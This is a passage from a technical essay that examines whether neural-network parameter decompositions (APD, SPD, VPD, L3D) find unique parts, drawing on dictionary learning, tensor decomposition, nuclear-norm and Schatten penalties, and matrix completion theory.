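Some weight matrices may have far fewer parts than dimensions, like the query matrix with only 15 live subcomponents. Jin and colleagues study the corresponding dictionary problem, in which A has fewer columns than rows and the columns are linearly independent. Each entry of X is nonzero with probability θ, and the nonzero values follow a normal distribution. They search for a unit vector q that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of qᵀY, which favours a few large values over many moderate ones. If the columns are perpendicular,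 θ is at most 1/9 and there are enough samples, every local solution is close to a true column unless it lies near the region where q is perpendicular to all the columns. If the columns are not perpendicular, they first transform the data to make the columns nearly perpendicular.

These conditions are only sufficient, so a matrix that violates them may still have a unique factorisation. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, but for a problem with nonnegative rather than sparse factors. In this problem, a network with one hidden layer must reproduce data that are linear mixtures of sources. Its hidden activity must be nonnegative, and training minimises the squares of the activity and the weights. Each hidden unit ends up representing a single source if and only if the convex hull of the mean-centred source values contains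 a particular ellipsoid, which it may touch only along the coordinate axes. Roughly, this means the sources must reach extreme values in enough different combinations.

When this condition fails, the best solution mixes the sources, even though the data were generated from them and the optimisation succeeded. Whether the condition fails also depends on the mixing matrix, because the weight penalty favours certain alignments between sources. A decomposition objective can have the same problem, as APD's shortened pentagon columns suggest.

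### Where a network is sparse

To apply these theorems to a network, we need to know which factor is sparse. In the pentagon model it is the read vectors, since each reads a single input coordinate. In the middle layers of a language model, the sparsity is that each input needs only a few of the parts. We have no reason to expect the read or write vectors there to have few nonzero entries.

The most economical decomposition is unique in at least one simple case, where a single invertible weight matrix W has nothing after it and the inputs are sparse random combinations of as many independent directions as the layer has dimensions. A part contributes U_c(V_c·x) to the output, so it is removable on input x only if V_c·x is exactly zero. The total importance therefore counts how often V_c·x is nonzero. By the argument of Spielman and colleagues, the sparsest possible values of V_c·x are the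 coefficients of those directions. With enough inputs, the inputs alone therefore fix the read vectors V_c, up to scale, and W only determines what each part writes.

Superposition breaks this argument because it makes V_c·x rarely zero. In the pentagon model, the parts for absent features can be removed only because the bias and the ReLU discard their output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish a subcomponent's activation, which is V·x times the length of U, from its causal importance, and they expect many more subcomponents to be active than important. Dictionary theorems require unused coefficients to be zero, but in a network these coefficients may be nonzero without affecting the output.

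### Several matrices with the same parts

An analyst who had more than one matrix to work with would be in a better position. Suppose that one matrix is the 2 × 2 identity, and another uses the same two parts in different proportions:

```
[2  0]
[0  1]
```

This matrix rules out the diagonal directions because its top left and bottom right entries differ, and any combination of the two diagonal parts has equal entries there. Parts along the coordinate axes fit both matrices.

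A stack of matrices is a tensor, an array with three indices instead of two. If the i-th matrix is a sum of parts U_c V_cᵀ with weights g_ci, each part consists of three vectors: the write vector U_c, the read vector V_c, and a usage vector that lists g_ci for all matrices. Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, review when the parts are unique. A classical result covers tensors in which the write vectors are linearly independent, the read vectors are linearly independent, and no two usage vectors are proportional. The decomposition is then unique up to order and scale, and an algorithm called simultaneous diagonalisation finds it. For square invertible matrices, the algorithm multiplies one matrix in the stack by the inverse of another. This gives

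W₁W₂⁻¹ = U D₁D₂⁻¹ U⁻¹,

where the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ contain the weights. The write vectors are the eigenvectors of this product, and they are unique if the ratios of the weights all differ.

The condition on the usage vectors fails when two parts of a network's weights always occur in the same proportion. Adding more matrices will not separate them, and only their sum is unique. With a rotation, for example, an analyst can identify the plane in which it acts but not a preferred pair of axes within it. This is a good reason to group such subcomponents into one component of higher rank.

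Superposition violates the requirement that all read and write vectors be linearly independent. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal proved a more flexible theorem. The k-rank of a list of vectors is the largest number k such that any k of them are linearly independent. If a tensor is a sum of C parts, and the k-ranks of the write, read and usage vectors satisfy

k_U + k_V + k_G ≥ 2C + 2,

the decomposition is unique up to order and scale. The pentagon just meets this condition if we imagine one matrix for each feature, containing only that feature's column. Any two write vectors are independent but no three are, so k_U is 2. The five read vectors are all independent, and so are the five usage vectors. The sum is 2 + 5 + 5 = 12, which equals 2 × 5 + 2.

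For a 768 × 768 matrix, the k-ranks of the read and write vectors are at most 768 each. If there are enough inputs for the usage vectors to be linearly independent, the inequality allows up to 1,534 parts, about twice the dimension. VPD's average of about 415 live subcomponents is well below that, so the number of parts would not be the main obstacle. But the condition would be hard to check, because nobody has an efficient general method.

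Kothari and colleagues found a condition that can be checked efficiently and an algorithm that can decompose an n × n × n tensor into almost 2n parts, compared with 3n/2 in Kruskal's theorem, which had no efficient algorithm. Their result holds for "generic" parts, meaning all except a set of measure zero. Usage vectors with many exact zeros fall in such exceptional sets, so a sparsely used network would need separate treatment. If the parts are random, algorithms can handle about n^(3/2) of them, but they depend heavily on the randomness.

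*Finding a low-rank basis in a matrix subspace* (Nakatsukasa, Soma and Uschmajew, 2015) drops the requirement that each part have rank one. It considers all linear combinations of several matrices and looks for a basis (a set of independent matrices that generates all the others) with the smallest total rank. When a basis of rank-one matrices exists, finding it amounts to decomposing a tensor. In general the problem is NP-hard. If the lowest-rank matrix were easy to find at each step, choosing such matrices one by one, each independent of the previous ones, would give an optimal basis.

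Nakatsukasa and colleagues proved that all optimal bases have the same list of ranks. The matrices in those bases can still differ. For example, when two rank-one parts share a write vector, their combinations also have rank one, so low rank doesn't distinguish the original pair from other combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which this would matter. It runs 64 rank-one circuits, one at a time, in layers 21 neurons wide. The circuits form groups of eight that share their source or target neurons, so each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. VPD has to rely on its frequency penalty to split the groups.

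### What an analyst can observe

In a parameter decomposition, each input x has an effective weight matrix,

W(x) = Σ g_c(x) U_c V_cᵀ,

which contains the parts in proportion to their causal importance. If an analyst could observe W(x) for many inputs, these matrices would form a tensor, and Kruskal's condition would apply. But the network uses the same W on every input, and the analyst sees only what comes out. Setting W(x) equal to W for all x reproduces every output perfectly, and a stack of identical matrices contains no more information than one. Even the layer's own output on an input fixes only the vector W(x)x, which has 768 entries for a matrix with 589,824. The economy and removability conditions have to make up for this, and they are not among the assumptions of the tensor theorems.

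Derivatives of the output can sometimes provide the missing matrices. Consider a network with one hidden layer that adds up the values h(w_k·x + b_k), where h is a smooth nonlinear function and w_k contains the input weights of neuron k. The matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input is

Σ h″(w_k·x + b_k) w_k w_kᵀ.

At another input, the same rank-one matrices appear in different proportions. Rauchensteiner (2023), in *Finite sample identification of artificial neural networks*, used this to prove that a limited number of queries is enough to recover all the weights and biases of such a network, up to numerical error. The number of neurons may grow with almost the square of the input dimension, so the weight vectors can be in heavy superposition. They must be incoherent, meaning they do not overlap too much. The guarantee also requires a smooth nonlinearity. This excludes the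 ReLU, because its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. For networks with up to three hidden layers, Rauchensteiner gives a procedure that works in experiments but only partly proves that it works.

Rauchensteiner infers unknown weights from a network's behaviour, which is a different problem from decomposition, where the weights are already known and the aim is to divide them. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, study the first problem for ReLU networks. The function such a network computes stays the same if we reorder the neurons in a layer, or if we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Grillo and Montúfar proved that if the input and hidden layers are at least two neurons wide, there is an open region of parameter settings where the function determines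 all the weights up to these two changes.

The word "most" in their title refers to architectures, and the theorem does not imply that training ends up in such a region. Grillo and Montúfar also constructed regions in which no neuron is superfluous but the weights can vary continuously without changing the function. Even if we knew that a network's weights were unique, we would still not know how to split them, because every Q gives a factorisation of the same W. The ReLU does make individual neurons special, since it acts on each of them separately, but a mechanism can be spread over many neurons, as in the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons.

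### Factoring gradients

Gradients with respect to the weights are also observable, and they differ from input to input. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) apply a form of dictionary learning to them in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. Their method, L3D, takes the difference between the network's output on one example and its output on another, randomly chosen example, and computes the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. One learned matrix converts this gradient into coefficients, one for each of a fixed number of directions in weight space. L3D keeps only the largest coefficients in a batch, usually 10%, and a second learned matrix converts them back into a gradient. Training minimises the reconstruction error. Each direction, which Chrisman and colleagues call a subnetwork, has low rank and can span several weight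 matrices.

Of the methods described so far, this one comes closest to the setting of the uniqueness theorems, because it has many observed objects that are supposed to be sparse combinations of shared parts. Working in weight space also helps with superposition. The five columns of the pentagon overlap in the two-dimensional plane, but they are perpendicular to each other in the ten-dimensional space of 2 × 5 matrices, where each is written as a matrix that is zero outside one column.

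L3D recovered directions almost exactly parallel to the pentagon's columns, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference when several features are active. They then trained a network with ten inputs, five hidden neurons and ten outputs to multiply its input by a random matrix. Its parts share weights and are no longer perpendicular. L3D found one subnetwork for each input, with an error of 6.4%. The matrix coefficients they read from the subnetworks agreed well with the true ones (r² = 0.92).

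In another test, 30 inputs were split into six groups of five, and the inputs in each group were always active together. L3D used six of its eight available subnetworks, one for each group. This fits the tensor theorems, which also identify only the sum of parts that always occur together. The rank of the subnetworks was less clear, because Chrisman and colleagues expected each group to need rank five, but subnetworks of rank one reconstructed the gradients nearly as well.

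The hardest toy network had four hidden layers and computed the squares of five inputs. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, but the error rose to 32%. The fixed setting of 10% probably contributed to this, since with five subnetworks it allows each example only half a subnetwork on average. Moving the weights along one subnetwork's direction mainly changed the output for the corresponding input, even over fairly long distances.

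Chrisman and colleagues also applied L3D to an attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories. With 100 subnetworks, the error was 40%. Many subnetworks had a recognisable function, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". For one block of an image classifier, the error was 23%, but 40% of the subnetworks were never used and many of the others were harder to interpret. The dictionary theorems described above assume that the parts reproduce the data exactly, so they don't apply to results with errors this large.

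A more basic difficulty is that a gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights, not which part of the weights the network is using. The subnetworks do not have to add up to W, and L3D may return either a direction or its opposite, so even a unique factorisation of the gradients would not immediately give a decomposition of the weights. Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that, for some circuits, the effects of small changes may also poorly predict the effects of large ones. They suspect that gradients work well in current models because these models have more parameters than they need.

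### Agreement between runs

Bushnaq and colleagues support VPD with experiments rather than a recovery theorem. In one experiment, they checked whether two runs with different random seeds find the same parts. They matched each vector from one run with the most similar vector from the other, then averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

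| Objects compared | Average similarity of best matches |
|---|---|
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD subcomponents as rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| VPD components after clustering | 0.32 |
| VPD write or read vectors before training | 0.13 |
| VPD rank-one matrices before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
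| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |

The two runs agree far more than they would by chance, but far less than if they had found the same parts. The figure of 0.28 understates VPD's agreement relative to the transcoders. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their write and read vectors, so two subcomponents that match at 0.53 in each vector score only 0.28 as matrices. On vector similarity, VPD scores about 0.5 and the best transcoders score 0.81.

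The last four rows suggest a reason for the remaining gap. Consistency falls from 0.81 to 0.44 when the same kind of transcoder has to match only the model's final output and not the activations at each layer. VPD also trains on the final output, and it is slightly more consistent than the transcoders trained that way. This is consistent with recovery theory, in which fewer observations leave more solutions possible. However, the test cannot distinguish an objective with many equally good minima from an optimiser that stops at different imperfect solutions. Perfect agreement would not prove that the parts are right either. For example, the SVD of a matrix with distinct singular values gives the same answer every time, even for the two overlapping mechanisms that it mixes.

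Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these numbers matter. Networks may be easy to train because so many different weight settings work well, and they think decompositions could have a similar freedom. There would then be a space of optimal decompositions, all faithful to how the network computes. They consider consistency between runs desirable, but faithfulness closer to the purpose of a decomposition.

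## Nuclear norm and Schatten penalties as substitutes for rank

Gradient descent cannot minimise the rank of APD's components directly. Researchers in matrix recovery faced the same problem two decades earlier and replaced the rank with a continuous function of the singular values. APD uses one of these substitutes. SPD and VPD don't need a substitute because every subcomponent has rank one from the start. Each choice has side effects, several of which recovery theory explains.

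### The nuclear norm

Finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations is at least as hard as finding the sparsest vector that satisfies them, which is NP-hard. The sparse vector problem is the special case in which the matrix is diagonal, because the rank of a diagonal matrix is its number of nonzero entries. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, note that all known algorithms guaranteed to minimise rank in finite time take at least doubly exponential time.

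Maryam Fazel's 2002 dissertation, *Matrix Rank Minimization with Applications*, proposed minimising the nuclear norm as a practical alternative to minimising the rank. The rank counts a matrix's nonzero singular values, while the nuclear norm adds them up. The nuclear norm is therefore never larger than the rank on the set of matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1. Fazel showed that it is also the largest convex function with this property on that set, which makes it the best convex approximation to the rank from below.

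A small example shows why minimising the nuclear norm tends to produce low rank. Suppose an unknown diagonal matrix has diagonal entries a and b, and the only observation is a + 2b = 2. The nuclear norm, |a| + |b|, has a minimum of 1 at a = 0 and b = 1, which gives a matrix of rank one. Minimising the Frobenius norm instead gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, a matrix of rank two. But the true matrix could have been a = 2 and b = 0, which also has rank one and fits the observation. Minimising the nuclear norm would then give the wrong matrix, so any guarantee of recovery has to depend on the observations.

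### The restricted isometry property

Let A(X) be the list of observations of a matrix X, each a fixed weighted sum of its entries. Recht and colleagues define the restricted isometry constant δᵣ as the smallest number for which

(1 − δᵣ) ‖X‖ ≤ ‖A(X)‖ ≤ (1 + δᵣ) ‖X‖

holds for every matrix X of rank at most r. Here ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm and ‖A(X)‖ is the length of the list as a vector. If δᵣ is small, the observations nearly preserve the size of every matrix of rank r or less, so no such matrix can go unnoticed. For a true matrix X₀ of rank r, Recht and colleagues proved two theorems:

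- If δ₂ᵣ < 1, no other matrix of rank at most r gives the same observations.
- If δ₅ᵣ < 1/10, minimising the nuclear norm among all matrices that fit the observations returns X₀.

The first theorem holds because the difference between two distinct matrices of rank r has rank at most 2r, and the condition ensures that A does not map it to zero. In the example above, the two rank-one solutions differ by a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and −1. A maps this difference to 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, so δ₂ is at least 1 and the theorem does not apply.

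To prove the second theorem, Recht and colleagues take the error R, which is the minimiser minus X₀, and split it into a matrix R₀ of rank at most 2r and a matrix R₁ whose rows and columns are perpendicular to those of X₀. Nuclear norms of perpendicular matrices add up, so adding R₁ to X₀ raises the nuclear norm by exactly the nuclear norm of R₁, while adding R₀ can lower it by at most the nuclear norm of R₀. Since the minimiser's nuclear norm is no larger than that of X₀, the nuclear norm of R₁ is at most that of R₀. The error is therefore concentrated in a low-rank part, and a nonzero error of this kind would change the observations. But the minimiser fits the observations exactly, so R must be zero.

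For an m × n matrix of rank r, random observations satisfy the condition with high probability if there are at least c · r(m + n) log(mn) of them, where c is a constant. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10, that is about 276,000 times c. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later gave a much lower bound of 59,700. Checking the condition for a particular set of observations is at least as hard as minimising the rank, so Recht and colleagues could guarantee it only for random ones. They acknowledge that the constraints in many applications are not random.

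### Observations in weight decomposition

Weight decomposition can be written in the same form if the unknown parts P₁, …, P_C are placed as blocks along the diagonal of one large matrix. The rank of this matrix is the sum of the parts' ranks, and its nuclear norm is the sum of their nuclear norms. The observations are the entries of W, each of which is the sum of the corresponding entries of the blocks.

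These observations fail the condition. Let P₁ be any rank-one matrix Z, let P₂ be −Z, and let the other parts be zero. The large matrix then has rank two, but all the observations are zero. So δ₂ is at least 1, and neither theorem applies, even for r = 1. More observations of this kind cannot help, because the analyst already knows every entry of W.

The network's behaviour on data gives a different kind of observation. Suppose the network is a single matrix W, and we know that only part P₁ is needed on input x. Then P₁x must equal Wx, which is a linear observation of P₁. For the pentagon's weight matrix, an input containing only the first feature fixes the first column of P₁. Among all matrices with that first column, the one with the smallest nuclear norm has zeros everywhere else, and this is the part that APD and SPD are supposed to find. The restricted isometry property fails here too,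 since the observation does not constrain the other four columns. Minimising the norm still works because the true part is zero in those columns.

In practice the analyst does not know which parts an input needs. These unknown causal importances multiply the unknown parts, so the observations are no longer linear in the unknowns. The inputs also come from the training data, so the analyst has no reason to treat them as the kind of random observations the theorem requires.

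### Soft-thresholding and shrinkage

In practice researchers often add the nuclear norm to an error term and minimise the sum. Cai, Candès and Shen (2008), in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion*, give the exact solution for the simplest case, which is to find the matrix X that minimises

½ ‖X − Y‖² + τ · (nuclear norm of X)

for a given matrix Y and penalty strength τ. The solution keeps the singular vectors of Y, subtracts τ from each singular value, and sets any negative results to zero. This operation is called singular value soft-thresholding. To see where it comes from, take a single singular value y. The expression ½(x − y)² + τx has slope x − y + τ, which is zero at x = y − τ.

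The 2 × 2 matrix used earlier to illustrate the SVD has singular values 6.71 and 2.24. With τ = 2.5, they become 4.21 and 0:

```
[3  0]       [0.94  0.94]
[4  5]   →   [2.82  2.82]
```

Keeping the larger SVD piece without a penalty would give entries of 1.5 and 4.5. The penalty therefore keeps the right piece but makes it 37% too small, an effect called shrinkage. Every surviving singular value loses the same amount, so the weaker ones lose a larger share. Weighted versions of the nuclear norm can reduce the loss for the larger singular values.

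Shrinkage comes from trading the norm off against an error. When the solution must match the observations exactly, the minimiser can be the true matrix, unshrunk, as in the theorem of Recht and colleagues. The algorithm of Cai and colleagues for this case applies soft-thresholding repeatedly. After each step it adds the remaining error in the observations to Y, so Y grows until its shrunken version fits them.

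### Schatten-p penalties

A Schatten-p penalty raises each singular value σ to the power p and adds the results. With p = 1 this is the nuclear norm. As p approaches zero, σᵖ approaches 1 for every nonzero singular value, so the sum approaches the rank. The nuclear norm is 2 both for a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 and for a rank-one matrix with singular value 2. With p = ½ the sums are 2 and about 1.41, so the rank-one matrix has the smaller penalty.

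A smaller p also reduces shrinkage, because σᵖ becomes flatter as σ grows. Here are the results for the same matrix, with a penalty strength of 2.5:

| Method | Larger singular value (6.71) | Smaller singular value (2.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Best rank-one approximation | 6.71 | 0 |
| Nuclear norm | 4.21 | 0 |
| Schatten penalty with p = ½ | 6.21 | 0 |

The disadvantage is that the penalty is not convex for p below 1. In the last row, the best solution for the smaller singular value is 0, but there is also a local minimum at 0.96. Gradient descent starting from the original value of 2.24 stops at that local minimum and never removes the second piece. Giampouras, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2020) state in *A novel variational form of the Schatten-p quasi-norm* that, in theory, the Schatten minimiser recovers low-rank matrices at least as well as the nuclear norm minimiser, provided one can find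 it. Researchers are still developing algorithms to find it, as in *Dynamic Proximal Gradient Algorithms for Schatten-p Quasi-Norm Regularized Problems* (2026).

Computing the penalty directly requires an SVD at every step. Giampouras and colleagues avoid this by writing the matrix as a sum of outer products UᵢVᵢᵀ. They proved that for any p above 0 and up to 1,

Σ σᵢᵖ = min Σ (‖Uᵢ‖ · ‖Vᵢ‖)ᵖ,

where the minimum is over all outer products that add up to the matrix. The proof uses a result from the 1970s, which implies that the Schatten-p penalty of a sum of two matrices is at most the sum of their penalties. An outer product has only one singular value, ‖Uᵢ‖ · ‖Vᵢ‖. Splitting off one outer product at a time therefore shows that the right-hand side can never be smaller than the left. The SVD makes the two sides equal. For the matrix in the table and p = ½, the two columns each have length 5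 and cost 2 × √5 = 4.47 in total, while the two SVD pieces cost 4.09.

This is the only paper from the recovery literature that APD's simplicity loss builds on. Braun and colleagues store each component's matrices as sums of outer products and use ‖U‖ · ‖V‖ in place of each singular value in the penalty. Training then pushes the vectors towards the component's singular vectors. This is harmless within one component, because the component's effect on the network depends only on the sum of its outer products.

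Giampouras and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, every local minimum of the factorised form gives a local minimum of the original problem. However, their result concerns a single matrix and a fixed error function. APD trains many components at once and repeatedly changes which of them are active, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

### What the pentagon costs

In the pentagon example, the split that the penalty favours depends on which parts it includes. With columns of length one, the weight matrix has two equal singular values of √2.5 (about 1.58). The nuclear norms of the parts therefore sum to 3.16 for the SVD split and 5 for the five column matrices, which have a nuclear norm of 1 each. A penalty on all the parts regardless of the input favours the SVD, and a smaller p widens the gap. The totals are 2.51 and 5 at p = ½, and they approach 2 and 5 as p approaches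 zero.

Now suppose the penalty covers only the parts that are active on a given input. If one feature is present, the column split uses one part, and the penalty is 1. The SVD split uses both its parts, unless the feature's column is perpendicular to one of the two write directions. That can happen for at most one feature, because no two columns of the pentagon are perpendicular. So the SVD split's penalty is 3.16 for at least four of the five features.

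| Parts included in the penalty | Column split | SVD split |
|---|---|---|
| All parts, nuclear norm | 5 | 3.16 |
| All parts, p = ½ | 5 | 2.51 |
| Parts active on a single-feature input, nuclear norm | 1 | 3.16 for at least four features |
| Average over inputs at 90% sparsity, nuclear norm | 0.5 | 1.2 to 1.3 |

Which decomposition has the lower penalty depends on the data. An input with four features has a penalty of 4 under the column split, which is higher than under the SVD. If each feature were present more than about 63% of the time, the SVD would have the lower penalty on average, but a network trained on such dense data would not have learned a pentagon.

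The mechanisms are therefore selected here mainly because they are used sparsely, and the choice of norm matters much less. On single-feature inputs, counting ranks instead of adding singular values would still favor the mechanisms, with a total rank of 1 against 2. The norm does prevent merging, because a single component containing all of W would incur a penalty of 3.16 on every input that contains a feature.

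### Which splits minimise a sum of norms

The preference for the SVD is not peculiar to the pentagon. Let P₁, …, P_C be any parts that add up to W. By the triangle inequality, the sum of their nuclear norms is at least the nuclear norm of W. Two very different kinds of split reach this minimum:

- **Scaled copies.** Let each part be t_c · W, where the factors t_c are not negative and add up to 1. The norms of the parts are the same fractions of the norm of W, so they add up to it exactly.
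- **Groups of singular directions.** Assign every piece of the SVD to one of the parts. The nuclear norm of each part is the sum of its singular values, and together the parts contain each singular value once.

The complete set of minimisers is larger. Let W = UΣVᵀ be the SVD. The inner product of a part with UVᵀ (the sum of the products of their entries) is at most the part's nuclear norm, and these inner products add up to the nuclear norm of W. At the minimum, each part's inner product must therefore equal its nuclear norm, which happens exactly when the part is U S_c Vᵀ for some symmetric matrix S_c with no negative eigenvalues. The matrices S_c must add up to Σ but are otherwise free.

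A static nuclear norm penalty thus gives the same value for a complete separation of W as for a hundred copies of W/100. It also excludes many sensible decompositions. The two overlapping mechanisms considered earlier, which read directions 45 degrees apart, each have a nuclear norm of 1, for a total of 2, but the nuclear norm of their sum is only 1.85. The rank of a sum of two matrices equals the sum of their ranks whenever their row spaces meet only at zero and their column spaces do too. For nuclear norms, Recht and colleagues use the stronger condition that these spaces be perpendicular, and there is no reason to expect mechanisms to satisfy it.

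With p below 1, the scaled copies no longer minimise the penalty. The total penalty on a hundred copies of W/100 is 100 × (1/100)ᵖ times the penalty on W, or ten times for p = ½. Groups of singular directions still reach the minimum, so the penalty still favours the SVD over overlapping mechanisms.

### Components that become too small

APD penalises only the active components, so scaled copies of the whole matrix can again have a lower penalty than low-rank components. For example, suppose a 5 × 5 identity matrix is split into 100 components, with one active at a time and p = ½. A component that contains a single coordinate direction has a penalty of 1. A component equal to the identity divided by 100 has full rank, but its penalty is only 5 × √0.01 = 0.5. Its output is a hundred times too small, so the reconstruction error must have enough weight in the loss to rule it out.

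*Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps*, a forum post, reports an experiment in which this happened. The network was an identity map, and its inputs were spread evenly over all directions. APD divided the matrix equally among all the components when the minimality loss, which compares the outputs, had little weight. The simplicity loss was low, although no component had low rank. With more weight on the minimality loss, the outputs matched well and APD used the same high-rank components on every input. The post treats this as a success, since components that are always active together can be merged. That is reasonable, because these inputs give no reason to divide an identity map.

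The author also tried a penalty that does not depend on a component's size: the Schatten norm, (Σ σᵖ)^(1/p), divided by the Frobenius norm. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and larger for any higher rank. With p = ½, for example, it is 4/√2, or about 2.83, for any nonzero multiple of the 2 × 2 identity. With this penalty and a low weight on the minimality loss, the active components did become visibly low-rank, and together they formed a rough diagonal. The decomposition was still inaccurate because the outputs matched poorly, and the author does not recommend the penalty as a general replacement.

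The experiment also exposed a numerical problem. The slope of σᵖ is pσᵖ⁻¹, which grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so components that are about to disappear receive very large gradients. Adding a small constant inside the penalty avoids this.

A milder form of the same problem probably shortened APD's columns in the pentagon, and also in the larger model with 40 features in ten dimensions, where the average length was 0.94 of the correct value. We would expect this from soft-thresholding, since the simplicity loss pulls an active component towards zero while the minimality loss pulls it back. But the components still added up to the original weights, so the missing length had to be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that each component had learned small amounts of the other mechanisms to reproduce the interference between features. An objective that penalises only active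 components does little to discourage this, because storing weights in an inactive component adds no penalty on that input.

SPD removes the cause because it penalises a subcomponent's causal importance, not its size. Splitting a subcomponent into two half-sized copies roughly doubles the penalty, because both copies are still needed and so each has an importance near 1. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this is why SPD works even when the power p in its importance penalty is above 1. In a sparse autoencoder, a penalty with p above 1 would reward replacing one strong feature with many weak ones.

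Even so, SPD can shrink the importances themselves. On the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, a heavy importance penalty pushed the importances of clearly necessary subcomponents far below 1. This shrinkage is easier to notice than shrinkage of a subcomponent's vectors, because the analyst knows that a necessary subcomponent should have an importance of 1 but does not know how long its vectors should be.

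### Rank-one parts with several jobs

Rank is itself an imperfect measure of simplicity, as the theoretical network with 64 rank-one circuits shows. The network uses a construction from *Ping pong computation in superposition*, another forum post. The neurons in each layer form blocks, and each circuit belongs to a pair of blocks. The data start in one block, pass through the circuit's weights to the other block in the next layer, and then go back. A large negative bias switches off all the other blocks, so only one circuit runs at a time, without interference.

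If each block is a single neuron, the weights from eight source neurons to eight target neurons form an 8 × 8 matrix in which every entry is a different circuit. The matrix can be split into its 64 entries or into eight rows, each containing the eight circuits that share a target. Under either split, each input requires only one part, so the total importance is 1 for both. Rank does not distinguish the splits either, because a single row and a single entry both have rank one.

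The nuclear norm depends on the size of the active part. If all the entries are 1, a row of eight entries has a nuclear norm of √8, or about 2.83, while a single entry has a norm of 1. An APD-style penalty with p = 1 would therefore favour separate circuits. With p = ½, the ratio between the two penalties falls to 1.68, and it approaches 1 as p approaches zero. The sensitivity to size that causes shrinkage would be useful here, but it weakens as the penalty becomes more like rank.

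VPD's frequency penalty does favour the separate circuits. If each circuit runs at eight positions in a batch of text, the penalty is about 3,080 for eight row subcomponents and about 1,620 for 64 single-entry ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues base the logarithm in this penalty on a description-length argument. Each extra bit of precision in a subcomponent's numbers halves their rounding error. Every use of the subcomponent adds some error to the output, so subcomponents used more often need more bits to keep the total output error below a fixed limit. If the output error grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used 16 times as often needs two more bits per number. The argument assumes that rounding a subcomponent adds no output error where its importance is zero, and otherwise adds about the same amount for all subcomponents and inputs.

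The frequency penalty can't determine whether a row contains eight mechanisms. The same eight weights could belong to one mechanism that treats any of eight inputs the same way, and the penalty would favour splitting that one too. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. They want short descriptions of the whole computation, including the nonlinear steps, but the rank constraint and the frequency penalty only help shorten the description of the weights it uses.

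## Matrix completion and what limited observations can show

Recht and colleagues proved their guarantee for random observations that each mix all the entries of the unknown matrix, but real data seldom come in that form. For example, a film-rating service has a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each film, and knows only the few entries that users have filled in. Matrix completion is the task of working out the rest. It can succeed because a few factors account for much of people's taste, so the full matrix has low rank, at least approximately.

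In parameter decomposition, the analyst knows every weight but can only sample the network's behaviour, by choosing an input and an ablation mask and running the network. There are far more inputs and masks than anyone can try, so here too the conclusions have to go beyond the observations. Matrix completion is the part of recovery theory that deals most directly with when this is justified.

### Degrees of freedom and incoherence

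An n × n matrix of rank r has r(2n − r) degrees of freedom. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, count them from the SVD. The singular values contribute r free numbers. The first write vector has length one, which leaves n − 1 free numbers. The next must also be perpendicular to the first, which leaves n − 2, and so on, so the r write vectors contribute nr − r(r + 1)/2 in total. The read vectors add the same number. If fewer than r(2n − r) entries are observed, infinitely many matrices of rank at most r can fit them.

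Recovery can fail even when enough entries are observed. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) gives the example of a matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros everywhere else. Its rank is one, but a random sample of 90% of its entries will contain only zeros 10% of the time, and no method can then distinguish it from the zero matrix. An unlucky sample can also make recovery impossible when the matrix itself is not the problem. In a rank-one matrix with entries xᵢyⱼ, x₁ appears only in the first row, so a sample that misses this row gives no information about x₁.

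Candès and Recht exclude matrices like the one in their example with a condition on coherence. Let U be the space spanned by the r write vectors, eᵢ the i-th coordinate direction, and P_U eᵢ the projection of eᵢ onto U. The coherence of U is

μ(U) = (n/r) · maxᵢ ‖P_U eᵢ‖².

Coherence is 1 if the write vectors are spread evenly over all coordinates, and n/r if U contains a coordinate direction. With n = 4 and r = 1, the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has coherence 4 × 0.25 = 1, (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) has 4 × 0.64 = 2.56, and (1, 0, 0, 0) has 4. A matrix is incoherent if this number is small for both the write and the read vectors. *Matrix Completion With Noise* (2009) points out that extremely sparse singular vectors can make completion impossible. For instance, if all the nonzero entries are in the first row, we have to sample that entire row even if they are spread evenly along it, so low coherence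 in the read vectors alone is not enough.

### How many entries are enough

The main theorems all concern the same procedure, finding the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that match the observed entries. They show that if the matrix is incoherent and enough entries are observed at uniformly random positions, the procedure recovers it exactly with high probability. The theorems differ in how many entries they require. Candès and Recht proved the earliest result, and Candès and Tao improved the dependence on n by assuming a stricter form of incoherence. Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, removed the stricter assumption and gave an explicit constant.

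The table applies their formulas to a million-by-million matrix (a trillion entries) with rank 10 and the lowest possible coherence. C stands for constants that the theorems don't specify, and the μ's measure different aspects of coherence.

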